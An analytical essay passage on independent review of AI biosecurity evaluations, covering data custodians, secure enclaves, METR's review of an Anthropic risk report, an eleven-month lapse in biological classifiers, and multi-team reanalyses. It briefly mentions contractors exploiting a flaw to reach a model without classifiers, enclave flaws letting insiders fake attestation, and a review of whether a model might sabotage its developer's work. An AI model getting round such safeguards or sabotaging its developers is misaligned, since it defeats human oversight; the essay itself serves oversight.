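Suppose an evaluator tested a model on 300 virology questions and reported a score of 62%. The developer had promised to add stronger safeguards if the score reached 64%. The evaluator then deposited its files with a custodian, under access rules like those in the previous section. An independent virologist suspects that the graders marked some correct answers wrong and asks to check.

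| Part of the framework | What the custodian does |
|---|---|
| Safe project | Accepts her plan to mark the answers again and publish a corrected score. It would refuse a request to collect the model's most useful answers. |
| Safe person | Confirms her identity and expertise, asks about conflicts of interest, and trains her to handle hazardous text. She signs an agreement that lets her publish any errors. |
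| Safe setting | Gives her a computer with no internet connection in a supervised room. If she needs to test the model again, it runs in an enclave. |
| Safe data | Shows her all 114 answers marked wrong and a random 60 of the 186 marked right, with the questions, the key and the grading rules. It leaves out the graders' names. |
| Safe outputs | Has a biologist check her report. Scores, counts and general descriptions of the errors can leave the room, but question text and model answers can't. |

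She finds that 15 of the 114 "wrong" answers were right, and that 2 of the 60 sampled "right" answers were wrong. If that second error rate holds for all 186 "right" answers, about 6 were wrongly accepted. The corrected score is (186 + 15 − 6)/300, or 65%, which is above the developer's threshold.

But two mistakes in 60 answers are weak evidence. The corrected score could plausibly be from about 60% to 66%, so the custodian should let her read the other 126 answers before the developer acts on her finding. Limiting the data made the review safer but less accurate. A custodian that considers only the risk of leaks will tend to show reviewers too little to settle the question.

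Output checking also has to work differently in an AI-bio evaluation than in a statistical office, where checkers mostly worry about small groups and merging rows often solves the problem. An average from an evaluation is usually harmless, but one sentence explaining why an answer was right might be hazardous. The checker therefore needs to understand the biology, and should have to give a reason for every deletion.

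The enclave in this example is only part of the safe setting. An enclave can enforce rules about where data goes, but people have to decide whether the project is worthwhile and whether the virologist is competent.

### Cost, trust in hardware, and scale

Running the computation took only about 4% of the 28 minutes in OpenMined's trial. People spent the rest writing and approving it. The trial used public assets, and everyone was on one call. *Double Blind Evals* likewise identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, and says the hardware protection slows computation by less than 5%.

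*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), however, says confidential evaluations need "significant efficiency improvements" before they are viable for frontier models. The two claims are compatible, because a small slowdown on one chip doesn't mean many chips can work together securely. An H100 has 80 GB of memory. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter needs 1,000 GB, so it would take at least 13 H100s just to hold the weights. The chips have to communicate over encrypted connections, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that even the timing of those messages could leak information about the model.

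In early 2025, Tlaie and Farrell wrote that nobody knew whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. The Gemini pilots have probably shown that they can if the model is small enough to run on a single H100. The largest models will need protected clusters, which *Double Blind Evals* gives as the next goal. Agentic tests may be harder still, because an agent may need web searches or outside software, and enclaves protect secrets partly by restricting outside connections.

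Real models also raise a secrecy problem that GPT-2 avoided. In the 2024 trial, the evaluator could see the model's architecture. But Tinfoil (2026), a vendor that proposes enclaves for AI audits, points out that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive.

Users also have to trust the chip manufacturer. If its secret keys leaked, someone could forge attestation reports, and outsiders can't inspect the chip's lowest layers of software. Mistakes in the rest of the system may be a more likely problem. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in an enclave system that processes users' messages with AI, including eight serious ones that could have let attackers bypass its privacy protections. In one case, the system loaded configuration files after computing the software's hash, so a malicious insider at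 Meta could have used those files to run hostile code while the attestation still looked correct.

Finding such mistakes takes a lot of expert time. NCC Group (2025) needed ten consultants and 100 person-days to review Google's Private AI Compute, and the review didn't cover the underlying AMD-based platform. A small evaluator couldn't pay for such a review, but many evaluators could share one published review if they all used the same open-source system.

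Some reviews don't need an enclave. The virologist in the example could mark the old answers again in an ordinary locked room, because the transcripts don't contain the model's weights. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation even for work on a model's internals, because it gives the most control over sensitive material. But they think legal and political obstacles make it impractical across borders for now.

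## Outside experts who read the unredacted risk report

An enclave or a locked room lets a reviewer check one test. A developer's decision about safeguards usually depends on several tests and on assumptions about attackers and filters. The developer sets out the whole argument in a risk report and publishes it with redactions. Outside experts can look for mistakes in the argument by reading the full version and questioning the staff responsible for it.

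SecureBio read the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6. Andrew Liu of SecureBio, in a summary carried by Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, called the review "the first of its kind". That is fair for chemical and biological weapons, but outsiders had read unredacted Anthropic reports before. Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the text redacted from a pilot risk report, and METR (2026) later read an unredacted report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work.

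The unredacted report is especially useful to a biologist looking for inference errors. The Frontier Model Forum would keep full threat models, and the detailed reasoning from scores to risk, inside trusted networks. A biologist who reads only the public version may therefore be unable to tell whether a test measures a step that would really hold an attacker back. The full version should let her judge that.

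### METR's review of the section on automated research

METR reviewed another section of the same Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the process. On March 6, Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public supplement and let them question its staff in a shared Slack channel. METR sent a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft review on April 14 and the finished review on April 27. It published the review on May 8, nine weeks after starting.

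The supplement included an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster AI research, and the questions from a staff survey. The survey mattered most because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding. Anthropic reported that none believed the model met the threshold.

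METR raised nine issues. None were "critical", which METR defined as serious enough to make it disagree with the main conclusion. It called issues "significant" if they created meaningful uncertainty about a claim without changing that conclusion.

| Issue | Severity | Did METR need private material to find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted one person who never directly answered as a "no" | Significant | Yes |
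| The lowest answer on offer was "<50% chance" | Significant | Yes |
| Staff may judge AI's effect on their own work badly | Significant | No |
| Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant | No |
| AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it | Significant | No |
| The report left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements | Minor | Yes |
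| The survey's title and wording encouraged reassuring answers | Minor | Yes |
| Anthropic went back only to people whose answers implied more risk | Minor | No |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor | No |

The "<50%" option is a serious flaw. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model met the threshold, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have accurately reported that none of them believed the model met it. In the introduction's example, strong safeguards were worth having once the chance of danger passed 1%. A survey that can't distinguish 0.1% from 40% doesn't help with that decision. METR recommended adding a "<1%" option or letting people write in any percentage.

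The follow-up could also have skewed the result. Five people initially gave answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. Suppose that 4 of 16 people think a model meets a threshold, but a quarter of the people on each side misread the question and give the opposite answer. Six people then answer yes, three of them by mistake. Contacting only those six would correct their mistakes but miss the person who said no by mistake, leaving three yes answers. Contacting everyone would recover all four. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

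A biologist reviewing a verdict based on expert red-teaming should similarly ask what answers the experts could give, what they knew about the purpose of the exercise, and whether anyone had asked them to reconsider.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate to show this. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. An absence of reports would be less useful as evidence about biological weapons, because a company that had automated its research would probably boast about it, while someone planning an attack would keep quiet.

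Anthropic's claim covered research in "any domain", which includes biology. But METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said it lacked the expertise to investigate whether automation of AI research would give early warning of automation elsewhere. When different experts review different sections, someone needs to be responsible for claims that connect the sections.

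### Two versions of the same review

METR reviewed the report as it stood on April 27, then wrote an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. The updated review drops two of the nine issues, the miscounted answer and the missing word "modest". METR suggested replacing Anthropic's description of the survey with a more accurate statement that one person had not directly answered and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

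Changing a few words could fix both of these issues. The remaining seven concerned the survey's design or the reasoning, and fixing them would have required another survey or a better argument. METR therefore raised its rating for how clearly Anthropic had presented the evidence but still considered the evidence inadequate, so a developer's case can remain weak even after it corrects every misstatement a reviewer finds.

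METR was right to keep the original review. If it had published only the updated version, readers might never have learned that Anthropic had miscounted an answer, or that an outsider could discover the error only through private correspondence. METR recommends that readers refer to the original.

Awkwardly, METR removed the issues in its updated review before Anthropic had published the corrections. It promised a further update if the public changes materially affected its opinion. It would be simpler for the developer to publish a dated list of corrections, with the old and new wording, and for the reviewer to mark an issue as resolved only after checking that list. For a redacted passage, the reviewer could confirm the correction without quoting the passage.

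### What outsiders could tell about Mythos 5.1

The outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 mentioned in the introduction had only public evidence. They accepted Anthropic's verdict but worried about the small number of experts and a possible elicitation error on one automated test. Using all one million tokens the model was allowed on that test would cost $50 at Fable 5.1's price, whereas two to three hours of a suitable researcher's time would cost about $300 to $750 at the reviewers' estimated wages.

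Someone with the transcripts could probably settle much of this quickly. If the model finished after using 300,000 tokens, the limit probably didn't hold it back, although a different prompt might still have helped. If it was still improving its answer when the tokens ran out, the reported score is too low. The reviewers suggested that Anthropic publish scores at several token budgets, which would let everyone see whether the score was still rising without revealing the model's answers.

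A public reader can say that three experts are too few to assess an AI model's help with chemical weapons, but she can't see whether the three agreed or whether the summary left out a worried comment from one of them. A reader with their individual reports could check both.

The reviewers also noted that Anthropic gave third parties a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks. At a minimum, they wanted an outside assessor to see all the non-public data behind the verdict and get answers to follow-up questions, and they cited SecureBio's review as describing this approach. A stronger model needs a new outside review. METR's review, for example, applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it didn't cover the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

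### Eleven months without biological classifiers

In August 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which ran to 186 pages according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers, which block dangerous conversations, had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human-feedback platforms, where people talk to models and rate their answers.

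The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, often with checks too weak to stop "even CB-1 threat actors". A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the classifiers' blocking and their logging, so there was no record of the conversations they should have blocked.

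The affected traffic may have been a small share of the total, but that share understates the risk if an attacker can seek out the unprotected platform. Suppose classifiers block 99% of dangerous requests on 98% of a company's traffic and don't run on the rest. They block about 97% of dangerous requests on average, but none from someone who deliberately gets a job on the unprotected platform. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 one of its vendors could probably have hired a threat actor, for example as a red-teamer.

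Anthropic searched the old conversations by running another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message people had sent. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, 378 came from red-teaming exercises, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

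This is reassuring, but an outside reviewer would ask about the 348 red-teaming transcripts that staff left unread. If a would-be attacker could have joined as a red-teamer, the red-teaming transcripts are the obvious place to look for misuse. Even if 34 of the 378 transcripts had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 5% chance of including none of them. Reading the rest would take a few people a week or two.

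The search could also have missed harmful conversations. Checking a random sample of the unflagged transcripts wouldn't help much, because misuse is so rare. A reviewer could instead plant 100 conversations written to resemble known kinds of misuse and count how many the search flags. Someone with biological expertise would have to write the planted conversations and keep them as secure as any other hazardous test.

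The Next Web reports that Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as low, instead of the "very low" it published at the time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* specifies that the change concerned chemical and biological weapons that already exist. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, but believes the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. Raising the rating for this reason makes sense, because a gap that lasts eleven months is evidence about the company's ability to notice gaps.

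### Whether a reader of the February report could have known

Reading the February report more closely would almost certainly not have revealed the problem. Anthropic later wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so it contained no false statement about them for a reader to challenge. Removing the redactions would probably not have helped either, because Anthropic itself had not noticed the gap.

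A reviewer could have found the gap by asking for something that wasn't in the report, such as a list of every route by which people could reach the models, with a recent log entry from each showing that the classifiers were running. The feedback platforms would have had no such entry. A written assurance would not have been enough, since an employee who mistakenly believed that the classifiers covered everything could have given one in good faith.

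A practical test would be stronger. The developer could program its classifiers to block a harmless code phrase, and the reviewer could send the phrase through each route and see whether the model replied. Antivirus companies use a harmless test file for a similar purpose. The test involves no hazardous biology, and the developer could repeat it every day. It would still miss any route the developer forgot to list, so the reviewer would also need to compare the list with billing records or server traffic.

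Tips can reveal problems that reviews miss. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic about another problem, which turned out to involve contractors who had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and used it for work outside their assignments. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological content. According to The Next Web, Anthropic contained that model's exposure within 90 minutes of learning of it. The tip depended on someone knowing about the problem and being willing to report it, so developers should make reporting easy and safe for contractors.

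### What each level of access can reveal

These cases suggest six levels of access. A reviewer may have several at once.

| What the reviewer can use | Example | Errors she can look for |
|---|---|---|
| The public report | The outside review of Mythos 5.1 | Small samples, suspicious test conditions, gaps in the reasoning |
| The unredacted report | SecureBio's review of the chemical and biological section | Inference errors that depend on a hidden threat model |
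| Supporting documents and answers from staff | METR's review of the section on automated research | Selective reporting, and summaries that misdescribe the evidence |
| Questions, transcripts and individual scores | The escrow deposit proposed earlier | Item errors, scoring errors and analysis errors |
| The model, with and without its safeguards | SecureBio's tests before release | Elicitation errors |
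| Running systems and their logs | Anthropic's search of old conversations | Safeguards that aren't working, and routes the report left out |

Giving reviewers more access is more expensive and creates more ways for secrets to leak. It also requires reviewers with different skills. A virologist might be the best person to assess a threat model but not know how to find a misconfigured classifier, while an engineer who can trace every route to the model may not recognize a wrong answer key. A full review of a biological risk report needs both, and probably a statistician as well.

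In the introduction's example, a clean check cut the chance of a serious error from 20% to about 5%. Suppose half of all serious errors lie in systems the report doesn't mention. A document review that catches 80% of the other half would catch only 40% of all serious errors, so a clean result would reduce the chance of a serious error to about 13%. A reviewer should say which systems she checked, or readers may assume her approval covers all of them.

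### Redactions and omissions

Anthropic redacted passages from its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 if they would directly increase the risk of misuse, or if they would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree that the public benefit doesn't justify. Some external reviewers can read the redacted passages, as can Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team and its technical employees more broadly.

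Redactions made for commercial reasons need more outside scrutiny than those made for safety, because a company tends to overestimate the damage from disclosing its own secrets and underestimate what a skeptical reader could do with them. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic asked both the Stress-Testing Team and METR whether its redactions were appropriate. But in the review of automated research, Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR didn't assess whether Anthropic had been right to keep material such as the full survey out of the report.

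That survey also shows why counting redactions is a poor way to measure secrecy. Readers can see from a black bar that something is missing, but they can't see evidence the company never put in the document. METR read a version of an earlier report with five redacted passages restored, but the survey questions, whose lowest option was "<50%", came separately. Reviewers should therefore ask for an index of the evidence behind each important claim, including evidence the company decided not to use.

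For its August report, Anthropic also had its Mythos 5 model check whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The Next Web reports that the model had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and took 24 minutes. Its review was largely favorable, but one criticism was that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident when it could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them with the report.

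A search like this could give human reviewers useful leads, especially about omissions, since people can't read a company's whole Slack archive. But it can't replace an independent review, because Anthropic trained the model, gave it the task and had an interest in the answer. The model's own review includes a note about this conflict of interest.

### The AEF-1 standard and SecureBio's rules

A reviewer with excellent access may still need the developer's permission to publish. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic review METR's text for sensitive information. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. There is no sign that it abused this power, since it made no redactions and allowed a very critical review to appear. METR could say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, which would have made a veto conspicuous. METR wants future agreements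 to allow redactions but not a veto.

The veto matters even if nobody uses it, because a reviewer who knows that the developer can stop publication might soften a criticism without being asked. If developers could block reviews in secret, favorable published reviews would mean little, because unfavorable ones might be missing.

SecureBio has stricter rules for its model assessments. The rules build on AEF-1, a standard it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations. Under these rules, assessors request a model close to the version that users will get, and another without safety filters or safety training. They say publicly if their access was inadequate. They may accept money to cover an assessment's cost, but not if payment depends on the results, and they disclose the funding or lack of it.

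SecureBio keeps control of the analysis and the writing. It shows the developer a draft so the company can identify confidential business information, but the developer can't remove results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings. SecureBio itself withholds hazardous biology, based on an established list of questions that models should refuse or on advice from academics, civil society and governments. If it redacts anything, it says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. This rule is valuable because readers learn whether they have seen the main reason for a verdict.

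SecureBio's promise to publish errata also covers changes of opinion. METR's method of publishing both versions would also work for correcting reviewers' mistakes. A correction should state what the reviewer originally concluded, what was wrong, and whether the verdict has changed.

These rules would need additions for risk reports, because SecureBio wrote them mainly for testing models, where access means access to a particular version with particular settings. For a document review, the public account should list the documents the reviewers read, the ones they requested but didn't get, and the questions staff declined to answer. It should also disclose whether the reviewers' organization produced any of the evidence. SecureBio runs biology tests for developers, so it could end up reviewing a report that relies on its own scores. In that case, another organization should review the parts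 that rely on those scores.

Reviewers also need freedom to question the definition of a threshold. The Next Web reports that, in the August report, Anthropic said its models might give significant help with novel weapons to the people it worries about, but did not meet the reworded CB-2 threshold. A reviewer who checks only whether the evidence supports "below CB-2" might agree under the new wording and disagree under the old. She should report both answers and give her own estimate of the risk.

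### Who can require a review

In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, Anthropic commits only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive and public external review of its Risk Reports, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. This wording gives outsiders little to hold the company to, because Anthropic could invite reviewers only for sections where it expects approval without breaking the promise.

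The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint members of Anthropic's board, has the power to request an external review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) points out that the Trust had not used this power for the August report and thinks it should at least do so next time. This seems right, particularly since the August report corrected the previous report's rating for biological risk. A request from the Trust would be more credible if the Trust also chose the reviewers and received their findings directly, since Anthropic would then have less control over who the reviewers were and what they examined.

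Anthropic plans a Risk Report every three to six months, and METR took nine weeks to review one section. If reviewers start only when a report comes out, they may finish shortly before the next one replaces it. The Trust could instead appoint a biologist, a statistician and an engineer for a year at a time, and give them the evidence as Anthropic collects it. They would have time to test the classifiers on every route before the report came out, and Anthropic could correct its rating before anyone relied on it.

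## Several teams checking the same confidential study

METR found nine problems in one section of Anthropic's Risk Report, but nobody knows how many it missed. Two teams reviewing the same material separately could roughly estimate that number. Suppose one team finds nine problems, the other finds six, and three appear on both lists. The second team caught a third of the first team's problems, so its six are probably about a third of the total. That suggests there are about 18 problems, and the teams have found 12 and missed about six. If both teams tend to overlook the same things, the true number is higher.

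Few confidential studies of any kind have had several teams check them. Two of the best-documented cases come from air pollution and spinal surgery.

### The air-pollution reanalysis

In the 1990s, two American studies linked fine particles in the air to early death. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. The American Cancer Society study followed 552,138 adults in 154 cities and found a 17% gap. In 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used these results to support new limits on particles. Critics in Congress and industry demanded the data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

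Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute, which typically gets half its money from the EPA and half from the motor industry, to organize an independent reanalysis of their studies. The institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) reports that the institute's board appointed nine experts to select and supervise the team. The board excluded anyone who had worked on the two studies, but it didn't exclude critics. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published doubts about this kind of research.

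Thirteen teams applied, and the panel judged their skill, independence and experience with other people's data. It then checked for conflicts of interest, such as advocacy on the particle limits or close collaboration with the original researchers. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and the institute selected an audit group from four other applicants. The original researchers supplied data, answered questions and could publish comments, but took no part in the reanalysis. Krewski's team agreed to work in a secure computing facility and to return or destroy its copies of the data.

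For each study, the auditors compared random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates with the computer file that the researchers had analyzed. They also rebuilt parts of the data from earlier records. They found several errors:

| Study | Error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | A program stopped counting some people's time in the study too early | About 1% of follow-up time lost, mostly in two less polluted cities; no material change in the result |
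| Cancer Society | Programming errors left out 7,706 female former smokers and 5,421 deaths among women | Estimated risks rose slightly after correction |
| Cancer Society | A program left 83 asthma deaths out of the heart-and-lung category | None on total deaths, which included them |
| Cancer Society | A program filed 71 cardiovascular deaths under "other" | None on the final results |

The Cancer Society study had missed almost 10% of the deaths, but the main results barely changed. Krewski's team estimated gaps of 28% and 18%, compared with 26% and 17% in the original results.

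The missing women mattered more in a smaller group, women who had ever smoked. For them, the original data linked fine particles to a 27% increase in deaths from heart and lung disease (95% confidence interval, 8% decrease to 74% increase). After correction, the increase was 32% (1% to 72% increase). The errors had hidden a statistically significant result, and this kind of false reassurance would worry an AI evaluator.

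Krewski's team found these omissions by applying the researchers' selection rules to the Cancer Society's full list of 1.2 million people. Cancer Society staff had already noticed the two programming errors that caused them, so Krewski's team deserves only part of the credit. But a team that received just the finished file would have reproduced the published 17% and found nothing wrong.

The auditors couldn't check the Cancer Society study's pollution data, because the researchers had taken it from other sources and much of the documentation no longer existed. Krewski's team therefore built its own pollution dataset from EPA databases and got essentially the same results. However, both datasets overstated sulfate levels by about 50% because of an artifact in the measurements, which compiling the data again didn't remove.

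The team also tried other statistical models. Most made little difference, but adding sulfur dioxide weakened the link between particles and deaths. In the Six Cities data, allowing for the decline in particle levels over time cut the estimated increase in deaths from 32% to 16% in one type of model. The team's work supported the original calculations, but the team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

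### Two reviews of Medtronic's bone-growth product

Krewski's team worked years after the original researchers and already knew their results. In the second case, two teams worked at the same time without seeing each other's results. They examined rhBMP-2, a protein surgeons use to help bones in the spine fuse. After a controversy about the protein's side effects, its manufacturer, Medtronic, agreed in August 2011 to release its trial data through the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project.

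*Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) describes how Yale gave teams at the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University the same aims, funding and data on 2,091 participants in 17 trials. A coordinator passed on the teams' questions so that neither had direct contact with Medtronic. The peer reviewers saw only one of the two reports before publication.

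The next table gives the main results as relative risks, meaning the rate of an outcome with rhBMP-2 divided by the rate with the comparison treatment, usually a bone graft. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion at 24 months | 1.14 (1.03–1.25) for all surgical approaches | 1.05 (0.88–1.24) for one approach, 1.16 (0.96–1.41) for another |
| Cancer within 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98–6.00) |
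| Cancer within 48 months | 1.98 (0.86–4.54) | 1.82 (0.84–3.95) |
| Conclusion | More successful fusions, but too little pain relief to matter clinically; cancer evidence inconclusive | No proven advantage over a bone graft; possible important harms |

York found a statistically significant improvement in fusion and Oregon didn't, but their estimates are much closer than this difference suggests. Oregon analyzed each surgical approach separately, which makes sense if the approaches carry different risks, while York combined them to gain statistical power. One of Oregon's estimates is higher than York's but isn't statistically significant because it covers fewer patients.

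That choice probably explains only part of the difference. A simple weighted average of Oregon's two estimates is 1.10 (interval 0.97 to 1.25), which is still not significant. The teams also used different statistical models, and York had obtained data from an extra trial for its analysis of benefits.

The cancer results show a clearer advantage of having two teams. Neither made an obvious mistake, but together they gave doctors a fuller picture. York didn't report cancer at 24 months, so someone who read only its review would not have seen Oregon's significant result. Oregon advised caution about that result because the cancers were of different kinds, and by 48 months neither team found a significant increase.

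Both teams found much more in Medtronic's files than in the published papers. The University of York (2013) reported that only about 18.5% of the adverse events recorded in the randomized trials had appeared in the published literature. For the licensed version of the product, the figure was 10.5%. The effectiveness results changed little. One competent team with the full data could have found the unpublished adverse events, so access probably mattered more here than the number of teams.

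The trials had weaknesses that neither team could correct. In *Effectiveness and harms of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 in spine fusion* (2013), the Oregon team noted that the people assessing outcomes had known which treatment each patient received, and that the trials had recorded harms poorly. If a trial never recorded a side effect, more teams checking the files could not recover it. The BMJ's *First reviews are published* reported that the data would then be open to other researchers, but these limits would apply to their work too.

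### Twenty-nine teams and one soccer dataset

Two teams are too few to show how much honest analysts usually differ. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Every team had the same records on 2,053 players and 3,147 referees.

The teams expressed their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, which means the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a significant effect in the expected direction, and the other nine found no significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or height. Their expertise and prior beliefs didn't readily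 explain the variation in their estimates, and neither did other analysts' ratings of their methods.

The full range overstates the disagreement, because 22 of the 29 estimates were between 1.10 and 1.48. The estimate of 2.93 was very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66. The teams disagreed more about significance. Two teams picked at random would have had a 44% chance of disagreeing about whether the effect was significant, so such a disagreement is weak evidence that either team made a mistake.

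Comparing the analyses also exposed a problem with the shared data. The file listed each player's club and league at the time of data collection, but its red cards came from his whole career. Ten teams had controlled for club, league or both. The teams debated the problem only after they had exchanged results and one team leader noticed that these variables might explain some of the non-significant findings. The coordinators then asked the ten teams to rerun their analyses without the two variables.

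The project took 20 months. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* describes a less laborious method the researchers suggested, a multiverse analysis, in which one team runs every defensible analysis and reports all the results. That would have suited OpenAI's GPT-4 study well. One analyst could have tested accuracy and completeness for experts, students and both groups combined, with and without each correction. Readers would then have seen in how many of those analyses the gain was significant. But one team working from one file can repeat the same data error in every analysis.

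### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose each team has a 40% chance of missing a particular error. If three teams work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.4³, or 6.4%. But suppose 20% of errors are in shared materials that no team can question, such as a common answer key. All three teams will miss those, so the chance that they all miss an error rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.064, or about 25%.

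More generally, if *s* is the share of errors in such materials, *m* is each team's chance of missing any other error, and *k* is the number of teams, then

chance that every team misses an error = *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*ᵏ

| Teams | No errors in shared materials | 10% in shared materials | 20% in shared materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 46% | 52% |
| 2 | 16% | 24% | 33% |
| 3 | 6% | 16% | 25% |
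| 5 | 1% | 11% | 21% |

If 20% of errors are in the materials all teams share, adding teams can't bring the miss rate below 20%. Going from three teams to five lowers it from 25% to 21%. If someone is allowed to question the shared materials and this halves the errors in them, the miss rate falls to 16% with only three teams.

Teams can also have the same blind spots even when they share no materials. For example, each team might miss 10% of the easy half of errors and 70% of the hard half. The average miss rate is still 40%, but the chance that all three teams miss an error is 17% instead of 6.4%. Three teams of statisticians might all overlook a flawed virology question. A statistician, a virologist and an engineer would probably each miss more errors, but fewer errors would get past all three.

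### When checking needs new data

The air-pollution and Medtronic teams mainly reanalyzed existing data. A replication collects new data and sometimes gives a different answer. *Particulate Matter Exposures, Mortality, and Cardiovascular Disease* reports no link between particles and overall deaths in a separate group of American men. This doesn't prove the earlier studies wrong, since the people and the pollution estimates were different. But Krewski's team could not have learned this result from the original records.

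The difference between checking existing data and collecting more matters a great deal for uplift studies. In Active Site's laboratory trial, only nine of 153 people completed the core tasks. A second team could check the marking, the dropouts and the statistics, but it would still have only nine successes to analyse. Finding out whether AI doubles a novice's chances of completing the tasks requires more participants.

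Several small replications can produce conflicting results even when an effect is real. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the true effect were that large and two teams ran identical trials, both would detect it only 13% of the time, and one would detect it while the other missed it 46% of the time. Combining their data in one planned analysis would raise the chance of detection to roughly 60%. Teams running parallel trials should therefore agree in advance how to pool their results.

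### Uplift trials by 2026

By October 2026, no two organizations appear to have published uplift trials that used the same protocol and the same model. Several trials have asked similar questions, including a small one by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Their designs differ in almost every respect:

| Trial | Participants | Task | AI provided |
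|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's early study | 45 people in teams | Written plans | Earlier language models |
| OpenAI (2024) | 50 biologists and 50 students | Written answers in up to five hours | GPT-4 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) | 10 novices | Getting bacteria to make a harmless protein | Language models |
| Hong and colleagues (2026) | 153 people with little laboratory experience | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Leading models of mid-2025 |
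| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | Novices | Biology tasks on a computer | Several language models |

The two laboratory trials are the most alike, and neither found a significant benefit. But one had ten participants and used a different task, so it hardly counts as a replication of the other. The contrast between Zhang and colleagues' computer tasks and Hong and colleagues' laboratory tasks is also hard to interpret, because the participants, models and scoring differed too. A trial that gave the same novices both kinds of task with the same model would show how much the setting matters.

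NTI's working group could make future trials easier to compare. It plans to create a shared reporting template and identify what must stay the same for a comparison to be valid. It won't run evaluations, but it may outline study designs, without hazardous details, for organizations to carry out independently. NTI warns that good reporting can't show that two methods measure the same ability, so a common template alone won't make the trials in the table comparable.

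The group also plans an exercise that resembles the soccer study. Participants will take the same public or hypothetical finding and decide what it means for safeguards and release. The organizers will then work out whether disagreements come from the evidence, the assumed threat or the organizations' own thresholds. This could show how much the conclusions depend on who draws them, which checking the data would not reveal. The exercise won't find errors in anyone's confidential results because it won't use them.

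### Time, people and leaks

The air-pollution reanalysis was published 39 months after Harvard requested it, and the Medtronic reviews were published 22 months after the company agreed to them. A developer that reports on its models' risks every few months can't wait two years to decide on safeguards. But the analysis took only part of that time. Krewski's team signed its data agreement 11 months after Harvard's request. The Medtronic teams received the data about four months after the company agreed and produced draft reports about eight months later. Review and publication took another ten months. If evaluators agreed on the teams and contracts in advance, two statisticians could probably reanalyze a typical uplift study within a few weeks.

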